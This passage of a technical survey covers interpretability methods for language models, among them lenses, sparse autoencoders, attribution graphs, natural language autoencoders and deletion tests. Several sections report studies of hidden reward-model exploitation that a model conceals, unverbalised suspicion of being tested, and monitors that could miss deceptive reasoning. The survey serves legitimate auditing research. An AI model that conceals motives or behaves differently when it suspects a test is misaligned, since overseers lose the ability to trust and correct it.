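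Word frequency adds to the problem. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that a constant the model adds to each token's score in both lenses correlated at 0.656 with how common the token was. Common words such as "open" may therefore score higher in any reading, whatever the prompt. An investigator can allow for this by comparing the bridge reading with readings from unrelated prompts.

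In the same test, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, reports the opposite for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. There the J-lens scored higher on all six sets of prompts, with 0.781 against 0.432 on misspelled words, though both lenses did very badly on rhymes and associations. The tests used different models and measures, so they don't show which lens is better for small models in general. They suggest that an investigator should check a lens on each new model before relying on it.

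*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the evidence on larger models no longer comes only from Anthropic. The review describes the J-lens as useful but limited, and suggests using it to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

A lens's output is hardest to interpret when a word is missing from it. At the misspelled word "aganst", the J-lens did not show "against" in any layer, but the R-lens ranked it first in layer 4, so the information was present. A better lens can reduce such omissions, but some information may never take a form that a lens for words can read.

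*Verbalizable Representations* describes a task in which the lens missed information the model was using. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue passages whose lines broke at a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference to the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

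The model could have worked out that the bridge was closed even if "closed" were missing from every layer of the bridge run. Similarly, a monitor that looks for signs of deception could find none when the model is being deceptive. The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the representations they identified, and they note that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass those representations, as the line breaks did.

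## Learned stand-ins for parts of the network

A lens describes hidden states using words from the model's vocabulary, and it did not reveal the character counts that Claude used to decide where to break lines. Many researchers instead train a second network on the model's hidden states that learns its own units of description. The explanation still comes from inside the model, but it also depends on a surrogate, because the second network imitates a hidden state or a layer. An investigator therefore has to check how closely the second network matches the original and whether it produces its results in the same way.

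### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron is one entry of the vector that an MLP's nonlinear function outputs. Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation, though they are the obvious choice, because many seem to respond to unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

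A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this spreading. It turns a hidden state h into a long list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually kept at length 1. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise, on average over many hidden states,

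‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

Suppose a hidden state h from the bridge prompt has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has a "repairs" feature with direction (1, 0), a "1950" feature with direction (0, 1) and a "closed in 1950" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state exactly from 3 of "repairs" and 4 of "1950", or from 5 of "closed in 1950". The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so the loss is lower with the single feature. This would be true whether the model had combined the two facts or kept them apart, because the loss depends only on the numbers in h. The autoencoder's use of "closed in 1950" therefore doesn't show that the model had combined them.

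Investigators name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, and the names can be wrong. In a study of two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than the concept an investigator wants. In one set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on every prompt. A readable feature also does not prove that the model learned anything, since sparse autoencoders find readable features even in networks with random weights.

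### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state at one point in the network, but explaining a procedure also requires showing how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that MLPs make this difficult, because a feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder therefore imitates the MLP itself, using a short list of active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. Its loss compares the prediction ŷ with the MLP's output y, while a sparse autoencoder's loss compares the reconstruction ĥ with the hidden state h.

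Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained versions on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

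Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded words that almost any imitation would get right. Even so, a surrogate that gives a different answer on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

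Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term that makes up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the features are accurate. The researchers compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

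The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next words. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the effect on t of one unit of s. The input to t is the sum of its incoming arrows. In the bridge example, a "closed in 1950" feature might receive 2.0 from "closed", 1.5 from "1950" and 0.5 from an error term. An eighth of its input would then have no explanation, since error terms have no incoming arrows.

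Graphs leave more unexplained on some prompts than on others. On one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back through features to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. Another prompt was a request for Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse. People also prune the graphs before reading them, typically to about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

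### Checking a graph against the model

A graph describes the corrected replacement, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The last-digit and approximate-size paths seem to be separate in the model, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what the model will do when one of them is suppressed.

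They also ran many of these tests. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when they removed the first. When they disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two models diverged a great deal over more layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a single arrow between nearby layers than for a long chain of arrows.

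The case studies were also fairly lenient tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They held the attention weights fixed during these changes, so the tests couldn't detect effects that depended on the model attending to different tokens.

That omission could matter more for the bridge question than any error term. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", as a model with induction heads would. The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the match between the two uses of "Aunt". If a model answered the bridge question from S4, the graph would probably show an arrow from "closed" to "no" but not the match between the two mentions of 1950.

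The number of steps in a graph can also be misleading. When each layer of the small model had its own transcoder, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The sparsity penalty favours this because one feature that writes to many layers usually incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model uses such a sequence, their graph is unfaithful to it.

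Several groups outside Anthropic have re-implemented the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. One public library now covers small open-weight models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce numbered features that somebody has to name. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, start with two extra copies of the language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. They train the two copies together to minimise

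L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is a description that the verbaliser wrote for h, and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fit as the fraction of variance explained, which is R² applied to hidden states:

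FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. The finished autoencoders, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies reached about half of that score before their joint training began. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser learned its style, and perhaps some of its assumptions, from a model that was guessing from the text, without access to the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

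### Good reconstruction from a false description

The loss rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, presumably because the two copies had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

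A description in ordinary words can still be false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such a mistake may do little harm to the reconstruction, since the wrong chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. The verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. Claims were more often true if they concerned the general topic rather than details, or if they recurred at several positions.

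A description with a high FVE can also omit something that matters. Suppose a hidden state differs from the average by a vector of length 10, and the part that favours "no" over "yes" has length 1. That part makes up only 1% of the squared length, so a description could omit it and still reach an FVE of 0.99. In the swaps with the Jacobian lens, the lens directions accounted for a small part of a concept's variance but most of its effect on the answer, which suggests that such an omission is plausible.

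The most serious difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may draw conclusions that the original model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this possibility the most worrying one. If a hidden state from the bridge prompt contained only "bridge", "1950" and "closed", the verbaliser might write that the bridge was shut for repairs that year, and an investigator would read this as evidence for S2. A sparse autoencoder can add much less to what the hidden state contains, since it applies one matrix and a threshold. An investigator can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but has no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

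### Tests with known answers

Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know by other means what a hidden state should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five such tests. On all three models, the descriptions became more useful for recovering the known information as training went on, though the gain on a classification test for Opus 4.6 was only from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ too much for a clean comparison, but this result is a reason not to rank descriptions by how well they reconstruct the hidden state. A language model that only read the prompt would probably do well on these tests too, so the results show that the descriptions contain correct information but are weak evidence of how the model used it.

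A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and no access to the training data. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

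Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biases in reward models. The natural language autoencoder succeeded, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the invented study, and it sometimes named the study even on generic prompts. This hardly matters to an auditor, who uncovers the concealed information either way. But it makes the verbaliser's description weaker as an explanation of one answer, because the study may have come from the verbaliser's weights and not from the hidden state it was describing.

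Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. Before Opus 4.6 finished a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, and related words to match. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. When they instead replaced the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the model's behaviour didn't change.

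Another edit is more convincing because the edited words didn't include the answer. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adding the resulting difference to the hidden state made odd numbers more common than adding a random vector did. The descriptions had evidently captured something that came before the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

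### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This finding didn't depend on the autoencoder, so it strongly supports the hypothesis that the descriptions had suggested.

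In the other case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this explanation. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and that the model attended to it more strongly than to the tool's result. The graph is also a learned stand-in, but it came from a different kind of training, and there is no obvious reason for both methods to be wrong in the same way.

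The audit's most consequential finding cannot be checked as directly, because nobody can look up what the model believed. Anthropic reports that in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, although the model never wrote this down. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. To test the finding indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a suspicion. The signs became more common when they added a vector for being tested to the hidden states, and less common when they subtracted it. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to reduce them.

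This is good evidence that the measure correlates with something like suspicion, but the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers read 50 random positions per response and counted the response if any of them showed suspicion, so a larger sample would have given higher figures. The method also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's own writing than in the descriptions. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

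### Going back to neurons

Some researchers doubt that the second network is worth having. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including kinds that differed from the training examples. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the hidden states. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where it could measure progress directly. The result is evidence against using these features as detectors, but the experiment didn't test whether they help an investigator trace the steps to an answer, something a probe can't do.

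In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputes the reason for having a second network, arguing that neurons were never badly tangled. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable in one well-known image model. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and extended to others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

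Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how much weak activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

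Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fired. A vague description could pass that test, since random text is usually about something else. They also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word. Substituting the simulated values for a removed neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

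The 92.2% figure may not carry over to other models. In a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the figure comes from a single model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. The post reports measurements on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token, which a reader of an explanation has to deal with, was about twenty times larger in the biggest model than in the smallest.

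Two posts on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026 examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to add different concepts on different occasions. It also relies on the Jacobian lens to interpret what the neuron adds.

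Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, much as sparse autoencoders had performed worse than probes. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models.

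If these findings hold for large models, investigators could build attribution graphs without replacing the MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, already trace circuits this way, and report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure they tried. These results can both be right, since transcoders and sparse autoencoders are different stand-ins, and transcoders may still give shorter graphs. But a graph made of neurons would need no error terms for the MLPs, and its arrows would connect actual parts of the model.

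The other gaps would remain, because studying neurons doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, and a written description of a neuron is itself a small surrogate that can fit the neuron's behavior badly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic. It adds that even a perfect set of units would have to pass information through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so the weights would link components that never interact in practice.

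In the bridge example, an investigator could look for neurons that respond when a year falls within a closure and switch them off while the model reads the passage without S4. If the model uses those neurons to compare dates, the log-odds should fall from 2.7 towards −1.0. If they stay at 2.7, other neurons may have made the same comparison. An inaccurate copy of the network can't explain the result, though it could if the investigator had switched off a transcoder feature instead.

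## Whether explanations predict the effect of changing the input

People who use surrogates generally judge an explanation by whether it predicts the effect of changing the prompt. People who study a model's internals accept this test but don't think passing it is enough. The test measures what *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) calls behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted words affect the prediction. Mechanistic faithfulness would require evidence from the model's internal representations. For example, deleting sentences from the bridge passage can't show whether the model compared the dates or reacted to the word "closed".

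### Deletion tests on the bridge

The two most common scores compare the model's confidence on the full prompt with its confidence on a reduced one. As *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defines them, comprehensiveness is the change when the most important parts are removed, and sufficiency is the change when only those parts are kept. With log-odds as the measure of confidence,

comprehensiveness = log-odds(full prompt) − log-odds(chosen parts removed)

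sufficiency = log-odds(full prompt) − log-odds(only chosen parts kept)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. For S2 and S4 together, comprehensiveness is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0 and sufficiency is 0. For S2 alone, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.3. S2 does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness because either sentence is enough on its own.

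A deletion curve removes the need to choose how many parts to test. The investigator deletes the parts one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area is better because it means that confidence fell early.

| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2, S4, S1, S3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
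| S2, S1, S3, S4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 2.20 |
| S1, S3, S2, S4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 2.40 |
| Average of all orders | 3.0 | 2.825 | 2.1 | 0.825 | −1.0 | 1.69 |

One-at-a-time deletion and Shapley values both rank S2 first and S4 second, so both get the best possible area of 0.40. But the one-at-a-time scores of 0.4 and 0.3 add up to a predicted drop of 0.7 in the log-odds when both sentences are deleted, and the actual drop is 4.0. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show this error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also use a test that compares the predicted and actual effects of many deletions.

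The second row of the table shows that a correct explanation can do badly on a deletion test when the prompt contains redundant evidence. Suppose the model normally compares the dates in S2 and uses S4 only when S2 is missing. An explanation that names S2 and ranks S4 last would describe the user's case correctly, but its area of 2.20 is worse than the average of 1.69 for random orders.

Longer outputs need a different measure of confidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token of its original output. It then rescales the curve to run from 1 to 0 and replaces each value with the lowest one reached so far. This makes curves easier to compare, but it hides any deletion that made the original output more likely, such as removing a sentence with evidence against it.

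### Prompts unlike any in training

The bridge passage still reads normally without S2 and S4. Deleting single words usually leaves something no one would write, and the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model handled the original. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model gives a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. If an explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive", those words can be tested alone in at least two ways. Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72. Replacing them with words from other reviews gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The chosen words therefore keep 79% of the original phrase's gain over the empty input under deletion, but 39% under replacement.

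Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions of this test on attention and gradient scores from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens and counted how often these preserved more of the prediction than random sets of the same size. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens with the most attention beat random sets 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, the same model scored higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved the figure for attention across the 55% threshold they use for positive evidence.

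In 18 of the 56 deletion tests, the chosen words did worse than random ones. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Raw comprehensiveness scores don't expose such failures, because removing almost anything damages the output. In a related test on the written reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the steps ranked as important had a high comprehensiveness score, 0.95, but beat random steps only 19% of the time.

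Replacement has its own weakness, since words borrowed from other texts can bring in evidence for or against the answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They score a token by comparing the probability of the response given the real prompt with its average probability over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt:

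A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

A negative score means that the model would have assigned the response a higher probability with some other token in that position. In one case this led to a successful prediction. Llama-3.2-1B gave a garbled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe, and part of the label "Passage:" had a negative score, with part of "Sentence" among the preferred alternatives. Changing the label to "Sentence:" made the answer coherent. But the study tested only seven prompts, on models with fewer than two billion parameters.

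A model can also fill in what the investigator removed. Rezaee and colleagues found that comprehensiveness was limited for every method they tried, because the model could still write plausible text from what it had learned in training. If the bridge were famous, the model might answer "no" even if the passage were empty.

### Comparing methods on the same model

Even a test that removes words in a sensible way can favour one method over another if it removes a different number of words for each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this problem in a popular test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps most of the text, so the model's prediction barely changes. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average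 of 80 words, while attention kept 17 and value zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time inside the model, kept 8. Sufficiency (higher is better in this version) was 0.132 for random scores, 0.052 for attention and 0.032 for value zeroing.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four bridge sentences would keep only 0.8 sentences on average. Raising them to the power 0.385 gives about 0.77, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41, which keeps two sentences on average without changing their ranking.

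The ranking changed a great deal. On the same film reviews, attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two for sufficiency, and random scores fell from second place to last. Across five datasets, no method was clearly best at sufficiency on either Llama or Mistral-7B. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM, a new method by Huang and Chan that combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models. This is weaker evidence for Grad-ELLM than it seems, because they chose how many layers it uses by its performance on this same kind of test. Its lead also depends on BoolQ, since value zeroing is narrowly ahead on both models in their figures for the other four datasets. Random scores matched or beat three of the seven older methods on each model.

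The best method also depends on the task. In ordinary deletion tests on Llama, Huang and Chan measured how often the answer changed as they removed more of the text. Attention did better than plain gradients on film reviews (0.257 against 0.168, with 0.177 for random scores) but worse on BoolQ (0.239 against 0.296, with 0.229 for random scores). The same reversal occurred with Mistral. A comparison made on film reviews is therefore little help in choosing a method to explain the bridge answer.

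Huang and Chan left out surrogates like LIME and Shapley scores, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their own surrogate with two gradient methods and attention rollout on Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. With 32 deletions per answer, the surrogate did best on every model and dataset, both at finding the most important sources and at predicting the effects of deletions. However, both tests measure the effects of deletions, which may favor the surrogate because it was the only method that learned from deletions. Huang and Chan raise the same concern about value zeroing, which in theory should score highest on any test that measures how far the probability falls. They reduced this advantage by counting changed answers instead.

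The comparison inherently favors methods that directly measure the effect of deletions, but whether this is unfair depends on what the explanation is for. If "S2 influenced the answer" means only that the answer would change without S2, such a method should score best. If it means that the model computed the answer from S2, a high score is much weaker evidence that the method explains the answer well, because nobody has shown that the method that best predicts the effects of deletions also best identifies how the model computed the answer.

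Among methods that rely on deletion, the most important difference seems to be whether they delete parts in combination. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and two versions of Shapley scores, one fitted to probabilities and the other to log-odds, all did better than deleting one feature at a time. For most or all of the models, each Shapley version did slightly better than the other when comprehensiveness was measured in the units it was fitted to, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

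LIME performed less consistently in tests that Basu and Chakraborty ran on BERT. It had the best sufficiency on single-sentence film reviews, at 0.617 against 0.394 for gradients, but on full-length reviews it scored 0.182 against 0.519 for gradients. On BoolQ, none of the four methods they tried did significantly better than random words on any of 500 passages. A small share of a passage's words may not be enough to answer a question about it.

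Results for attention are hard to compare because each study computes attention scores differently. Huang and Chan take the last layer's weights, Basu and Chakraborty average over all heads and layers, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use rollout. Chlenski and colleagues found that rollout scores were almost uncorrelated with average attention, with an r² of at most 0.054, so a poor result for one method is little evidence against another. The 2019 dispute had a similar problem, since the conclusion depended on what each side required of attention.

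*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of an explanation is valid only if it changes the parts of the input that the explanation is about and measures the output that the explanation is meant to explain. In a test that met these conditions for the next token, the explanations' scores beat random rankings for 91% of tokens when words were deleted and 78% when they were added back. The scores' performance was at most weakly correlated with how closely they added up to the model's output (−0.26 and −0.22). A correct total is a basic requirement in methods like layer-wise relevance propagation, but it is apparently a poor guide to whether the scores predict the effect of a change.

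### Influence through the model's own text

All these tests are harder to interpret when the model writes several sentences before it answers. If it first writes "The repairs lasted from 1948 to 1952", an explanation of the final "no" may give S2 little credit. ContextCite's scores have the same problem.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. Their graph connects pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features that Ameisen and colleagues build. CAGE applies an existing attribution method to every sentence the model generates and scores the influence of both the prompt and the model's own earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Influence then passes along every path back to the prompt. With these shares in a matrix A, the total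 influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where A holds direct influence, A² holds influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose the sentence about the repairs gets 0.9 of its influence from S2 and 0.1 from S4. The final "no" gets 0.7 from that sentence, 0.1 directly from S2 and 0.2 directly from S4. Counting only direct influence makes S4 look twice as important as S2. Adding the indirect influence through the repairs sentence gives S2 a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and S4 a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

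Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving mathematics problems step by step, and answering questions that required several pieces of information. They removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE improved the area under the curve in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on the fact and question tasks and 16% on mathematics.

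Another test of CAGE, which didn't involve deletion, added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and checked whether the scores were spread fairly evenly over the original ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases. Which attribution method worked better with CAGE depended on the test. One method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. Another deletes sentences one at a time. On the smaller Llama model, deleting sentences did better than integrated gradients in the deletion test (0.213 against 0.229, where lower is better), but covered the original sentences much less evenly (0.420 against 0.635, where higher is better). The coverage test has its own bias, because it assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally.

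CAGE's arithmetic also depends on strong assumptions. It treats influence as passing along in fixed proportions, and it sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence that counts against the answer gets no score. Because the shares must add up to one, all the credit eventually goes to the prompt, even if the model supplied a fact from memory. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a way of tracing influence through the text, not as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

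### Ranking internal parts by intervention

Activation patching applies the same kind of test inside the network. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a ranking of a model's internal parts. The method can rank input tokens as well as attention heads, MLPs, single neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

For the bridge, the second prompt could again be the passage with "open" in place of "closed". Each part has a learned score s, and its output h is mixed with its value on the second prompt:

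h_mixed = α·h + (1 − α)·h_second, with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + c)))

At every training step, the method picks a random number k and sets c so that the values of α add up to k. When k is small, most parts carry values from the "open" passage, and only those with the highest scores stay close to normal. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the same scores must work for every k, they rank the parts by how much the answer depends on them, and each smaller set of parts is contained in the next larger one.

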